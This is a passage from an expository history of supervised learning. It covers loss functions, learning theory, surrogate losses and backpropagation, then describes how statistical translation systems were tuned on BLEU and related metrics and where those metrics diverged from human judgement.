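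As the systems grew, they needed more annotated data. When Magerman trained SPATTER on half as many sentences, its exact-match rate fell from 37.5% to 32.5%, and he had no treebank large enough to try twice as many. He joked that a parser could probably manage with his simple questions if it had half a billion annotated sentences, but that anyone able to collect so many might as well have the annotators do the parsing. Later projects used many more annotators. About 49,000 online workers labelled the photographs in ImageNet, which became central to computer vision.

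## 1984 to 2006: what the theory says supervised learning optimises

Trained spam filters, speech recognisers and parsers all came from much the same procedure, which minimises an average loss on examples. Between 1984 and 2006, researchers worked out in detail the goal of this procedure and how many examples it needs to get close to it.

### The best answer depends on the loss

Suppose a shop wants to predict how many days a parcel will take, and knows only the town it comes from. Of the parcels from one town, 50% take one day, 30% take two days and 20% take six days. Even with these exact figures, the best prediction depends on how much each kind of error matters, which Chow called the error's negative utility.

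The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The best prediction under this loss is the most probable delivery time, one day. The squared loss is the square of the difference between the prediction and the true value. Its average equals the variance of the delivery times plus the squared distance between the prediction and their mean, so the best prediction is the mean, 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.3 days.

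| Prediction | Average zero-one loss | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 | 5.30 |
| 2 days | 0.7 | 3.70 |
| 2.3 days | 1.0 | 3.61 |
| 6 days | 0.8 | 17.30 |

The best prediction under the squared loss never matches a parcel's actual delivery time, and the best one under the zero-one loss does not account for the parcels that take six days.

With the log loss, the model gives a probability for each possible outcome, and the loss is −log of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. If the true probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, forecasting those probabilities gives the lowest average loss, 1.03 in natural logarithms. An overconfident forecast of 80%, 10% and 10% has an average loss of 1.26.

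Hardt and Recht show that if the model can be any function, the expected risk is lowest when the prediction for each input is the best one for that input alone. For each input, the ideal predictor therefore gives that input's most probable label under the zero-one loss, its mean label under the squared loss and the probabilities of its possible labels under the log loss. If the label is always 0 or 1, its mean is the probability of a 1, so the squared loss and the log loss have the same target. This is why Stern's program for SpamAssassin could use the squared loss and still have the probability of spam as its target.

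Even the ideal predictor makes errors. If the town is the only input, no amount of training will bring the error rate for these parcels below 50%, but adding another input, such as the courier's name, might.

### Likelihood, cross-entropy and divergence

IBM's speech group trained its models by maximum likelihood, while many later descriptions of training speak of minimising cross-entropy or divergence. These are the same thing. If p stands for the true probabilities and q for the model's, the cross-entropy is the average log loss:

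H(p, q) = −sum over outcomes y of p(y) × log q(y)

If q equals p, this is the entropy of p, written H(p), which is 1.03 for the parcels. Any excess over H(p) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model from the true probabilities:

D(p, q) = H(p, q) − H(p) = sum over outcomes y of p(y) × log [p(y) / q(y)]

The divergence for the overconfident forecast is 1.26 − 1.03 = 0.23. Divergence is never negative. Since log z is at most z − 1, −D is at most the sum of q(y) − p(y), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. As *Cross-entropy and KL divergence* explains, H(p) does not depend on the model, so the model with the lowest cross-entropy also has the lowest divergence.

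Now suppose the shop has records of ten parcels, of which five took one day, three took two days and two took six days. The likelihood of these records under a model is

q(1)⁵ × q(2)³ × q(6)²

The negative logarithm of the ten records' probability, divided by ten, is the cross-entropy with the observed shares in place of the true probabilities. The parameters that make the records most probable therefore minimise both the cross-entropy and the divergence from the observed data. The forecast of 50%, 30% and 20% makes the ten records about ten times as probable as the overconfident forecast does. SLDS LMU's *Information Theory for Machine Learning* treats the average over the sample as an approximation of the average over the true distribution that improves as the sample grows.

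The squared loss fits the same scheme. If a model describes the outcome by a bell curve of fixed width around its prediction, the log loss is the squared error times a constant, plus another constant. The course notes *Maximum Likelihood (ML) Estimation* therefore describe the mean squared error as the cross-entropy between the data and a bell-curve model. Minimising the squared loss leads to the mean even when the data don't resemble a bell curve, as with delivery times of one, two and six days.

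If no model in the family matches the true probabilities, maximum likelihood with plenty of data picks the one with the smallest divergence from them. That model may not make the fewest errors, as IBM found with hidden Markov models. The divergence is infinite if a model gives zero probability to something that happens, which also explains why IBM had to smooth its trigram probabilities.

### How far to trust the score on the examples

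The shop has records of some parcels and wants to predict others. In the Soviet Union, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis studied when success on the examples carries over to new cases. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik describes learning as having three components: a source of inputs, a supervisor who returns an output for each input, and a machine that can compute any function from a given set. Empirical risk minimisation picks the function with the lowest average loss on the examples, in the hope that its expected risk is low too. He notes that least squares and maximum likelihood are cases of this principle.

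A function may have the lowest empirical risk in the set by chance. If 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right, but that person is no more likely than anyone else to guess the next ten correctly. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that empirical risk minimisation is reliable only if, with enough examples, the empirical risk comes close to the expected risk for every function in the set at once.

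For a finite set of functions, the size of the gap is easy to work out. Take a single function, chosen before anyone has seen the examples, and a loss between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that n independent examples make the function look better than it is by t or more:

P(expected risk − empirical risk ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

With N functions, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most N times as large. If δ is the acceptable probability of failure, setting N × e^(−2nt²) equal to δ gives

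t = √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

For one million candidates, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, ln N is 13.8 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so t = √(16.8 / 20,000) = 0.029. If the chosen candidate gets 4% of the examples wrong, with 95% confidence it will get at most about 7% of new cases wrong. The table gives the largest gap, in percentage points, for other values.

| Candidates | 100 examples | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
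|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| 1 million | 29.0 | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| 1 trillion | 39.1 | 3.9 | 0.39 |

A million times as many candidates add only one percentage point to the gap at 10,000 examples, because the formula contains the logarithm of their number. The guarantee holds for any source, as long as the examples are drawn from it independently and the list of candidates is fixed in advance. The error rate can still be high. If all million candidates are bad, training will pick a bad one and estimate its error rate fairly accurately.

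A weighted sum has infinitely many possible settings, so counting them is no use. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead measured the largest number of inputs that a set of functions can label in every possible way, now called the VC dimension. The rule "block messages with at least t exclamation marks" has a VC dimension of 1. It can label any single message either way, but given two messages, it can never block the one with fewer exclamation marks and let the other through. For weighted sums of k inputs plus a constant, the VC dimension is k + 1. With a VC dimension of h, Vapnik's bound on the gap is

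√[(h × (ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this is 3.7 points for the exclamation-mark rule and 13 points for a weighted sum of 20 inputs.

### Learning as programming without a programmer

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, added the question of how long learning takes. He defined learning as acquiring a program for a task by any means other than explicit programming. He called a class of programs learnable if some procedure can use examples to find a good approximation to any program in the class. The procedure must succeed with high probability, whatever distribution the examples come from, and its running time may grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem and the accuracy required. Researchers later called this "probably approximately correct" learning.

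Valiant worked with simple logical expressions, partly because expert systems such as MYCIN used little more. He imagined a robot that can recognise elephants and teaches other robots by calling out "elephant" whenever one appears. Suppose the robots can check ten yes-or-no properties, and an elephant is any animal with a certain combination of them. A learner starts with all 20 possible conditions, such as "has a trunk" and "has no trunk". Each time it hears "elephant", it crosses out the conditions the animal fails to meet. The remaining conditions are its program. The program may miss unusual elephants, but it never mistakes another animal for an elephant, because the learner never crosses out a condition that all elephants meet.

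Valiant proved that 2h × (S + ln h) examples are enough, where S is the number of conditions and 1/h is both the permitted share of missed elephants and the permitted probability of failure. With S = 20 and h = 20, about 920 elephants give 95% confidence that the program misses no more than 5% of them. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues connected this theory with Vapnik's by showing that a fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution exactly when the VC dimension is finite.

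Some programs are short but cannot be learned efficiently. A good cipher is easy to compute with the key, but an opponent who has seen many messages and their encrypted versions still cannot encrypt the next one. If such ciphers exist, no efficient training procedure can learn them from examples. Valiant expected that beyond a certain difficulty people would have to do some explicit programming, for instance by breaking a complicated concept into simple ones and teaching these in order. Later systems learned very complicated skills without such help. This is consistent with the cipher argument, which shows only that some programs cannot be learned efficiently. Recognising a face or translating a sentence may be much easier to learn than a cipher.

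### Losses that stand in for errors

Because the error count gives gradient descent no slope to follow, training programs for classifiers usually minimise a surrogate loss instead. (Translation researchers later found ways to train directly on an evaluation score.) As with the perceptron, let the correct label y be +1 or −1, and let the sign of the score s decide the model's answer. The product ys is then positive if the model is right, and grows as the score moves further to the correct side of zero. Three common surrogates depend only on this product:

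| ys | Error | Logistic loss, ln(1 + e^−ys) | Hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ys) | Exponential loss, e^−ys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 2.13 | 3 | 7.39 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.14 |

All three are convex, meaning a straight line between two points on the curve never passes below the curve. If the score is a weighted sum, the average loss is also convex in the weights, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a valley that is not the lowest.

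The support vector machine, which Vapnik and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on the squared weights. If a weighted sum can separate the two classes and the penalty is small, the result is the boundary with the widest empty space on both sides. For example, if two good messages have 0 and 1 exclamation marks and two spam messages have 4 and 6, the boundary is at 2.5, halfway between 1 and 4. Removing the messages with 0 and 6 exclamation marks would not move it, because only the nearest messages, called support vectors, determine its position. A support vector machine can also draw curved boundaries by using a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two examples that has the same effect as adding many features, without having to calculate them.

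Boosting combines many simple classifiers into one, and its best-known version, AdaBoost, minimises the exponential loss. On the ten messages that illustrated the first spam filter, the best single threshold blocks mail with two or more exclamation marks and misclassifies one message, an error rate of 0.1. AdaBoost gives this rule a vote of ½ ln(0.9/0.1) = 1.10. It then multiplies the weight of the misclassified message by e^1.10, or 3, and the weights of the other nine by 1/3, so that the misclassified message counts as much as the other nine together. In the next round, the best rule is to block mail with four or more exclamation marks, because it classifies that message correctly. The final classifier adds up the votes of all the rules.

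A surrogate is useful only if minimising it also reduces errors. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out exactly when this happens. Suppose that a share η of the messages with a particular input are spam. If φ is the surrogate loss, the average loss of giving them the score s is

η × φ(s) + (1 − η) × φ(−s)

At s = 0 the slope of this expression is (2η − 1) times the slope of φ. If φ slopes downwards at zero and spam is the more likely label, the average loss falls as s rises above zero, so the best score is positive. If good mail is more likely, the best score is negative. Bartlett and his colleagues proved that a convex surrogate leads to the right classifier if and only if it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there. The logistic, hinge and exponential losses all meet this condition.

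A loss with a kink at zero can fail to identify the more likely label, even if it always falls as ys rises. One example in their paper is e^(−2ys) when ys is negative and e^(−ys) when it is positive. If the probability of spam is between one third and one half, the best score under this loss is exactly zero, which does not favour "good" over "spam" although "good" is more likely.

Surrogates that pass the test still differ in what the score means. If the probability of spam is 0.8, the best score is 1.39 under the logistic loss and 0.69 under the exponential loss, and either score determines the probability. Under the hinge loss, the best score is 1 whether the probability is 0.51 or 0.99. But the hinge loss gives a tighter guarantee about errors. If its average is within 0.01 of the minimum, the error rate is within 1 percentage point of the lowest possible. For the exponential loss, the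 same gap guarantees only that the error rate is within about 14 points.

These results assume that the model can be any function. The filter that used a weighted sum of exclamation marks was more limited, so it made two errors on the ten messages when its logistic loss was lowest, even though it was possible to make only one.

### Backpropagation

In a neural network with several layers, each unit calculates a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. A weight in an early layer affects the loss only through all the later layers, which makes the slope of the loss with respect to that weight harder to find. Backpropagation calculates these slopes efficiently. Researchers rediscovered it in the 1980s, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular in 1986.

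Take a tiny network with one input x and two weights. The first layer computes h = max(0, w₁x) and the second computes s = w₂h. Let x = 2, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3, so that h = 1 and s = 3. If the desired output is 1, the squared loss is (3 − 1)² = 4. Backpropagation starts from the loss and works backwards:

- the slope of the loss with respect to s is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4;
- the slope with respect to w₂ is 4 × h = 4;
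- the slope with respect to h is 4 × w₂ = 12;
- the slope with respect to w₁ is 12 × x = 24.

With a step size of 0.01, w₁ drops to 0.26 and w₂ to 2.96. The output becomes 1.54 and the loss 0.29.

Each step reuses the slope from the step before, so one backward pass gives the slopes for all the weights. This takes about as much computation as running the network a few times. Changing each weight separately to measure its effect would take a million runs for a network with a million weights.

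The loss of a layered network is generally not convex in its weights, so gradient descent may not reach the minimum. The method still worked well on some tasks, such as reading postal digits. Vapnik describes a five-layer network that learned from 9,709 examples by backpropagation and misread 5.1% of 2,007 test digits, compared with about 2.5% for people. But in 2006 Bartlett and colleagues observed that methods based on convex losses had "largely displaced earlier nonconvex methods, such as neural networks". Neural networks regained the lead in the 2010s.

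### Overfitting

A model overfits when it matches accidental features of its training examples and so does worse on new examples. In his lecture slides *Statistical Learning Theory*, Bousquet calls this an artificially good agreement with the data.

Suppose a word appears in just one training message, which is spam, and a filter scores messages by this word alone. The logistic loss keeps falling as the weight of the word grows, so the weight would increase without limit and the filter would become certain that the word means spam. Regularisation prevents this by favouring some models over others in advance. One common method, weight decay, adds a penalty on the squared weights:

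ln(1 + e^−w) + 0.1 × w²

The minimum is now at w = 1.18, which gives a 76% probability of spam. If ten messages contain the word and all are spam, the first term counts ten times and the probability rises to 94%, so a more confident prediction requires more evidence.

Vapnik gave a general reason for such penalties. A larger set of functions can fit the examples better but also allows a larger gap between the empirical and the expected risk. He therefore proposed arranging the functions in nested sets of increasing size, finding the best function in each, and choosing the one with the lowest sum of empirical risk and permitted gap. Limiting the size of the weights is one way to make such sets. On the postal digits, training with a special form of weight decay reduced the error rate from 5.1% to 4.1%, or about 20 fewer mistakes on the test set.

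People can also overfit a test set by trying many models on it, as Magerman warned about parsers. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* looked for this in more than a hundred contests on the website Kaggle. Contestants could repeatedly check their scores on one set of examples, but their final ranking depended on a different set, used only once. The paper compared the results on the two sets and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

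### Why the bounds fail for large networks

Hardt and Recht describe a neural network with about 1.6 million parameters, trained on 50,000 small photographs from ten classes. If a computer stores each parameter in 32 bits, the number of possible settings is finite, so the formula for a finite set applies. The natural logarithm of that number is about 37 million, and the formula then says that the gap between the error on the training examples and the error on new ones is at most 1,900 percentage points. The gap can never exceed 100 points, so this limit guarantees nothing. Bounds based on the VC dimension usually become just as useless once a model has more parameters than examples.

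Yet the network made no errors on its training photographs and classified about 86% of new ones correctly without explicit regularisation. Weight decay and training on randomly cropped photographs raised this to about 89%, so they helped but were not the main reason the network did well on new photographs.

In another experiment, researchers replaced the labels of the training photographs with random ones. The same kind of network again fitted every training label, but did no better than chance on new photographs. A theory based only on which functions a network can represent and how many examples it has fitted cannot distinguish these two cases, because in both the same network fitted the same number of examples perfectly.

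Adding parameters can even reduce the error on new examples. For some families of models, this error rises as the model approaches the smallest size at which it can fit all the training data, and falls again beyond that size.

A better explanation has to take account of the data and the training procedure. For weighted sums with more weights than examples, Hardt and Recht show that gradient descent on the squared loss, started from zero, reaches the perfect fit with the smallest squared weights. This has a similar effect to weight decay, but without an added penalty. Some bounds depend on the size of the weights and on how clearly the data separate into classes, and these can remain small however many weights there are. Such results are easier to prove for weighted sums than for deep networks.

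### Different functions with the same score

A low expected risk restricts a model only on inputs that its source often produces. In the first spam example, none of the ten messages had more than eight exclamation marks. A filter that blocks every message with two or more therefore makes the same single error on them as a filter that blocks only messages with between two and twenty. The two filters disagree about every message with more than twenty. If one message in 100,000 from this source has that many, their expected error rates differ by at most 0.001 percentage points, which no ordinary test set could reveal.

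Functions can also differ on inputs that look ordinary. Suppose that in the training messages the word "free" and red text appear only together. A filter could give "free" a weight of 2 and red text a weight of 0, or the reverse, or give each a weight of 1. All three filters give the same score to every training message, and also to every test message from the same source. But a message with "free" in black text gets 2 points from the first filter, 0 from the second and 1 from the third. Weight decay would select the third, because its squared weights add up to 2 instead of 4. That preference comes from the penalty, not from the examples. Collecting more messages from the same source would not distinguish the filters as long as the two features still appeared together.

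Valiant accepted this consequence. His definition requires teacher and learner to agree on nearly all natural inputs, and he considered their behaviour on unnatural ones irrelevant. He suggested that thought experiments about unnatural situations might be meaningless. This is reasonable when the learner will only meet natural inputs. But spammers change their messages when filters start to block them, so a filter soon receives mail that its training source would rarely have produced, and the bounds do not cover such mail. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that anyone who draws conclusions from a test score beyond the original source and task must state the extra assumptions and provide separate evidence for them.

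## 2002 to 2009: translation systems trained on the score that judged them

From 2003, translation researchers no longer needed a surrogate loss in the last stage of training. They tuned the final weights of their systems directly to maximise BLEU, the score that public evaluations used to rank those systems. They could also retune the same system on a different score, so their experiments show how the choice of score changes the translations.

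### From grammar rules to phrase tables

The first commercial translation systems were programmed by hand. For Systran, the best known of them, linguists wrote dictionaries and rules for analysing a sentence in one language and building its equivalent in another.

In the late 1980s IBM's speech group applied its own formula to translation. To translate a French sentence F, its program looked for the English sentence E with the largest value of

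P(F | E) × P(E)

The group estimated the first factor, the translation model, from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both languages. The second factor was a language model like the one in the group's speech recogniser. Kishore Papineni of IBM later told the story as a fable in a talk, *A Modern Machine Translation Parable*, in which a hare that can only count always beats a "Linguistically Savvy Tortoise".

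By the early 2000s the leading statistical systems translated whole phrases. Such a system divides a sentence into short phrases, looks each one up in a table of phrase pairs collected from translated texts, and arranges the translations into a sentence. It can produce a huge number of candidate sentences and has to choose one.

### Computing BLEU

A speech recogniser's errors are easy to count because there is one correct transcript. But a sentence can have many good translations, so people had to rate the output, which was too slow and expensive to do after every change to a system. In 2002 Papineni and his colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU, an automatic measure that compares a system's output with one or more human translations, called references. It is based on the idea that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional one (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002, *Corpus-based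 Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*).

Suppose the reference is "the minister said on Monday that the talks had failed" and the output is "the minister said on the Monday the talks failed". BLEU counts how many of the output's sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference.

| Length of sequence | Sequences in the output | Matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 9 | 8 | 0.89 |
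| 2 words | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 3 words | 7 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 4 words | 6 | 1 | 0.17 |

All nine words of the output occur in the reference, but "the" occurs three times in the output and only twice in the reference, so one "the" doesn't count. Without this rule, called clipping, every word of the output "the the the the" would count as a match.

BLEU multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root, which gives 0.38 here. It then multiplies the result by a brevity penalty. If the output has c words and the reference has r, the penalty is 1 when c is greater than r, and otherwise

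e^(1 − r/c)

The output has nine words and the reference has ten, so the penalty is 0.89 and the BLEU score is 0.38 × 0.89 = 0.34. Without the penalty, a system could score well by producing only the words most likely to match. The output "the minister said on" has four perfect shares, but the penalty reduces its score to 0.22.

In a real test, a program adds up the counts over all the sentences before it calculates the shares. When there are several references, a sequence counts as a match if it occurs in any of them. Researchers often multiply the score by 100.

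### Finding the breakpoints

IBM's formula multiplies two probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and researchers then gave each term its own weight and added further terms, such as one for the number of words:

score of a candidate = λ₁h₁ + λ₂h₂ + … + λₘhₘ

The system outputs the candidate with the highest score. The values h, called features, come from models already trained, mostly by counting, so only the weights λ remain to be set. There are typically about 15 weights.

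At first researchers set these weights by maximum mutual information, the surrogate that IBM had introduced for speech. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) showed how to set them to optimise the evaluation score itself. *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (Macherey, Och and colleagues, 2008) explains that the method changes the weights along one line at a time, for example by varying a single weight and keeping the others fixed.

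Suppose a system has to translate the German sentence "Die Gespräche sind am Montag gescheitert", and the reference is "the talks failed on Monday". It scores three candidates using two features, the logarithm of the translation probability, with a weight of 1, and the logarithm of the language probability, with a weight of w.

| Candidate | Translation feature | Language feature | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
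| the talks are on Monday failed | −2 | −10 | 2 |
| the talks failed on Monday | −4 | −6 | 0 |
| the talks on Monday | −10 | −3 | 1 |

The scores are −2 − 10w, −4 − 6w and −10 − 3w. Plotted against w, each is a straight line, and the system chooses the translation with the highest line. The first two lines cross where −2 − 10w = −4 − 6w, at w = 0.5, and the second and third cross at w = 2. The system therefore chooses the literal translation when w is below 0.5, the correct one when w is between 0.5 and 2, and the one with the missing verb when w is above 2. Within each of these ranges, the choice and the number of errors stay the same, so a program needs to check only one value of w per range.

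The program does the same for every sentence in the tuning set and merges the breakpoints. Suppose the choice for a second sentence changes at w = 1.2 from a candidate with three errors to one with a single error.

| Value of w | Errors in first sentence | Errors in second sentence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.5 to 1.2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.2 to 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Above 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

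The program picks the middle of the best interval, w = 1.6. IBM's original formula corresponds to w = 1, which would give three errors instead of one. To optimise BLEU, the program stores match counts and lengths for each interval instead of error counts, adds them up over all sentences and calculates BLEU from the totals.

Candidates whose line is never on top don't matter. For instance, a candidate with features of −7 and −6 would lose to the correct translation at every positive or negative value of w. *Minimum Error Rate Training and the Convex Hull Semiring* (2013) points out that ignoring such candidates leaves so few to evaluate that researchers have even had people judge the remaining ones during tuning.

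The search is exact along each line, but changing one weight at a time can still miss the best overall combination, so researchers start it from many random points. The list of candidates is incomplete, so after each round the system translates the tuning sentences again with the new weights and adds any new candidates. Macherey and colleagues later extended the method from lists to graphs that contain far more candidates, and proved that the number of intervals never exceeds the number of links in the graph.

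Och found that taking the evaluation score into account during training often gave significantly better results. The practice spread quickly. In *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, a survey of twelve years of such research, Neubig and Watanabe call optimising for translation accuracy a fundamental part of virtually all modern statistical systems.

### The 2005 evaluation

NIST, which had run DARPA's speech tests, held yearly evaluations of translation into English. In 2005 each system translated 100 news articles from Arabic, Chinese or both, and four agencies supplied human translations as references. The table gives some of the BLEU scores NIST (2005) published.

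| Entry | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.513 | 0.353 |
| University of Southern California | 0.466 | 0.307 |
| IBM | 0.465 | 0.257 |
| University of Edinburgh | 0.397 | 0.251 |
| Systran | 0.108 | 0.147 |

Och had moved to Google by then. In a blog post, *The machines do the translating* (2005), he contrasted Google's models, learned from translated documents, with the large sets of handwritten rules that many commercial companies used. Most of the leading Arabic entries also used his tuning method, so the method does not explain Google's lead over them. Och himself mentioned computers that let the team run many experiments on huge amounts of data.

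### One system, several scores

Mauser, Hasan and Ney (2008), in *Automatic Evaluation Measures for Statistical Machine Translation System Optimization*, tested what happens when the score changes and everything else stays the same. They built a Chinese-English system from about 8 million sentence pairs. They then set its weights several times on the same news sentences, each time for a different measure, using a general-purpose search instead of Och's. Besides BLEU, the measures included three error rates:

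- Word error rate (WER) is the number of words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to get the reference, divided by the length of the reference.
- Translation edit rate (TER) also allows moving a block of words, which counts as one edit.
- Position-independent error rate (PER) ignores word order.

The table shows the results on the 2005 test, where a high BLEU score and low error rates are good.

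| Tuned for | BLEU | TER | WER | PER | Words per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 35.9 | 56.7 | 63.1 | 39.7 | 31.8 |
| TER | 34.6 | 55.7 | 62.0 | 40.4 | 29.2 |
| WER | 33.2 | 55.5 | 61.0 | 41.8 | 27.4 |
| PER | 35.1 | 57.3 | 64.5 | 39.8 | 31.9 |
| BLEU and TER together | 35.4 | 55.8 | 62.2 | 39.8 | 30.2 |

The system scored best, or nearly best, on each measure when it was tuned for that measure. But the version tuned for word error rate produced sentences 14% shorter than those from the version tuned for BLEU. Under word error rate, a word in the wrong place usually counts as two errors, one to delete it and one to insert it where it belongs, while a missing word counts as one. When the word order is uncertain, a system can therefore lower its error rate by dropping words.

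He and Way (2009), in *Improving the Objective Function in Minimum Error Rate Training*, give an example of the same effect with translation edit rate. If the reference is "The house is small", the output "That is a small house" has an error rate of 0.75, while "The house" has an error rate of only 0.5. They remark that such cases do little harm in an evaluation unless somebody builds a system to exploit them, but that tuning does this.

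He and Way also found that optimising a score is not always the best way to raise it. They also tuned their system for METEOR, which matches single words, including different forms of the same word, and measures how much of the reference the output covers. In an English-to-French test with one reference per sentence, the system scored 24.3 BLEU when they tuned it for BLEU and 25.1 BLEU when they tuned it for METEOR.

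The weights tuned for METEOR also had the higher BLEU score on the tuning sentences, 30.6 against 30.2, so the search for BLEU had missed better weights, and overfitting cannot explain the result. He and Way think that with only one reference, BLEU is so sensitive to small changes that it misleads the search. The result did not hold in general. In French-to-English translation, tuning for METEOR made the sentences 9% longer than the references and lowered BLEU by 1.3 points. On a Chinese-English test with several references, the score on each measure was highest when the system was tuned for that measure.

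### Does a higher BLEU score mean a better translation?

The case for BLEU was that its scores agreed with human ratings. Papineni and colleagues had 20 people rate Chinese-English translations by three programs and two human translators. The correlation between BLEU and the average ratings was 0.99 for judges who spoke only English and 0.96 for those who also spoke Chinese. In a similar test with Arabic, it was 0.98. But a high correlation is easy to get with only five translators, two of them human.

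Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, argued that a higher BLEU score is neither sufficient nor necessary for a better translation. It is not sufficient because BLEU hardly restricts the order of the matching pieces. In the example about the minister, cutting the output wherever a pair of neighbouring words doesn't match the reference gives five pieces, which can be arranged in 120 ways without lowering the score. "Failed the talks Monday the the minister said on" still gets 0.34. Some sentences from one of the best systems of 2005 had more than 10⁷³ such rearrangements.

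A translation can also be better without scoring higher, because a good translation can use different words from the reference. "On Monday the minister announced the collapse of the negotiations" shares no sequence of three words with the reference, so it would score zero if scored on its own.

These examples are constructed, but the 2005 evaluation provided a real case of BLEU disagreeing with human judges. The company Linear B entered a system in which people who knew no Arabic chose among phrases produced by a translation program and corrected the English. Human judges ranked this entry first, and BLEU ranked it sixth. Among the six fully automatic entries that people had rated, BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in ratings of how well the translations preserved the meaning. With Linear B included, the figure fell to 14%.

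Since Linear B's entry was partly human work, Callison-Burch and his colleagues also tested Systran. They trained a statistical system on so little text that its BLEU score was only just above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and found Systran's translations much better than one would expect from its BLEU score. One likely reason is that the statistical system had learned from the same parliamentary proceedings that supplied the test sentences, so it tended to use the same wording as the references. The gap between Google's and Systran's scores in NIST's table is therefore a poor measure of how much better Google's translations were.

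Callison-Burch and colleagues still considered BLEU suitable for comparing similar systems, tracking gradual changes to one system, and setting weights until something better came along. Evaluators responded differently to such doubts. NIST (2006) kept BLEU as the official measure in its next evaluation, but also used three other automatic measures and human assessment. The yearly Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) relied on human judgement. When Koehn, one of its organisers, sent participants their automatic scores in 2009, he reminded them that the official measure was human ranking of sentences.

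### A good judge can be a bad target

If BLEU is crude, tuning for a measure that agrees better with human judgments should improve translations. Och had expected this, writing that "improved evaluation measures lead directly to improved machine translation quality". Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) tested the idea in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*. They tuned Chinese-English and Arabic-English systems for many measures and had people compare translations of 200 sentences from each language.

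BLEU was at least as good a tuning target as METEOR and an extended version of translation edit rate, although both had agreed with human ratings better than BLEU in earlier studies. For Chinese, people preferred the system tuned for BLEU to the one tuned for the extended edit rate in 57.5% of comparisons. For Arabic, they preferred the BLEU-tuned system to one tuned for a version of METEOR in 62%. Several other comparisons showed no clear difference.

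A measure's correlation with human ratings describes how well it ranks translations by existing systems that nobody has tuned for it. But tuning looks for the candidates with the highest scores, including those the measure scores too highly. The choice of measure also affects the search. When Cer and colleagues repeated the tuning from different random starting points, the resulting BLEU scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points when they tuned for BLEU and 2.5 points when they tuned for the extended edit rate. Tuning for one elaborate measure also took much longer, at 393 hours compared with 24 for BLEU.

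Tuning a system for a better measure can still improve its translations. *Better Evaluation Metrics Lead to Better Machine Translation* (Liu, Dahlmeier and Ng, 2011) compared systems tuned for BLEU with systems tuned for TESLA, a family of measures that recognise synonyms and give less weight to words such as "the". In French-English comparisons, judges preferred the system tuned for the simplest version of TESLA 52% of the time and the one tuned for BLEU 29% of the time; the rest were ties. The TESLA system had the lower BLEU score, so choosing by BLEU would have meant picking the worse system. Results for Spanish and German also favoured TESLA, though the judges of the German translations rarely agreed with each other.

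### Learned metrics, 2022 to 2026

Neural networks have since replaced phrase tables, and the scores now often come from supervised learning. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes COMET, a neural network that scores a system's translation using the source sentence and a reference translation. Its developers trained it on human ratings from past WMT contests by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the rating. COMET can give a high score to a translation that conveys the right meaning in different words from the reference, and its scores have consistently matched human judgements better than BLEU's.

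Such a metric also reflects how people selected it. Researchers rank metrics by how well they agree with human ratings of contest entries. According to *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One* (2025), the standard version of this test gives too much weight to preserving meaning and too little to fluency. Metrics with the same bias do well on the test, so people go on to develop metrics that share it.

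Some learned metrics need no reference translation, so a system can generate many candidates and output the one with the highest predicted rating. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warn that an automatic ranking may favour systems that choose their output in this way. They published theirs only to help participants write their papers, and left the official result to human judges.

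Judging a system by a different metric from the one used to build it does not solve the problem. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) studied systems whose developers had used a metric to filter the training data or to choose among candidate translations. That metric's scores for individual translations agreed less well with human judgement, and scores from related metrics were distorted too, probably because learned metrics trained on similar ratings share many of their mistakes. The paper also introduced a correction that, for most language pairs, ranked systems and translations at the 2024 contest more accurately than leading metrics did.

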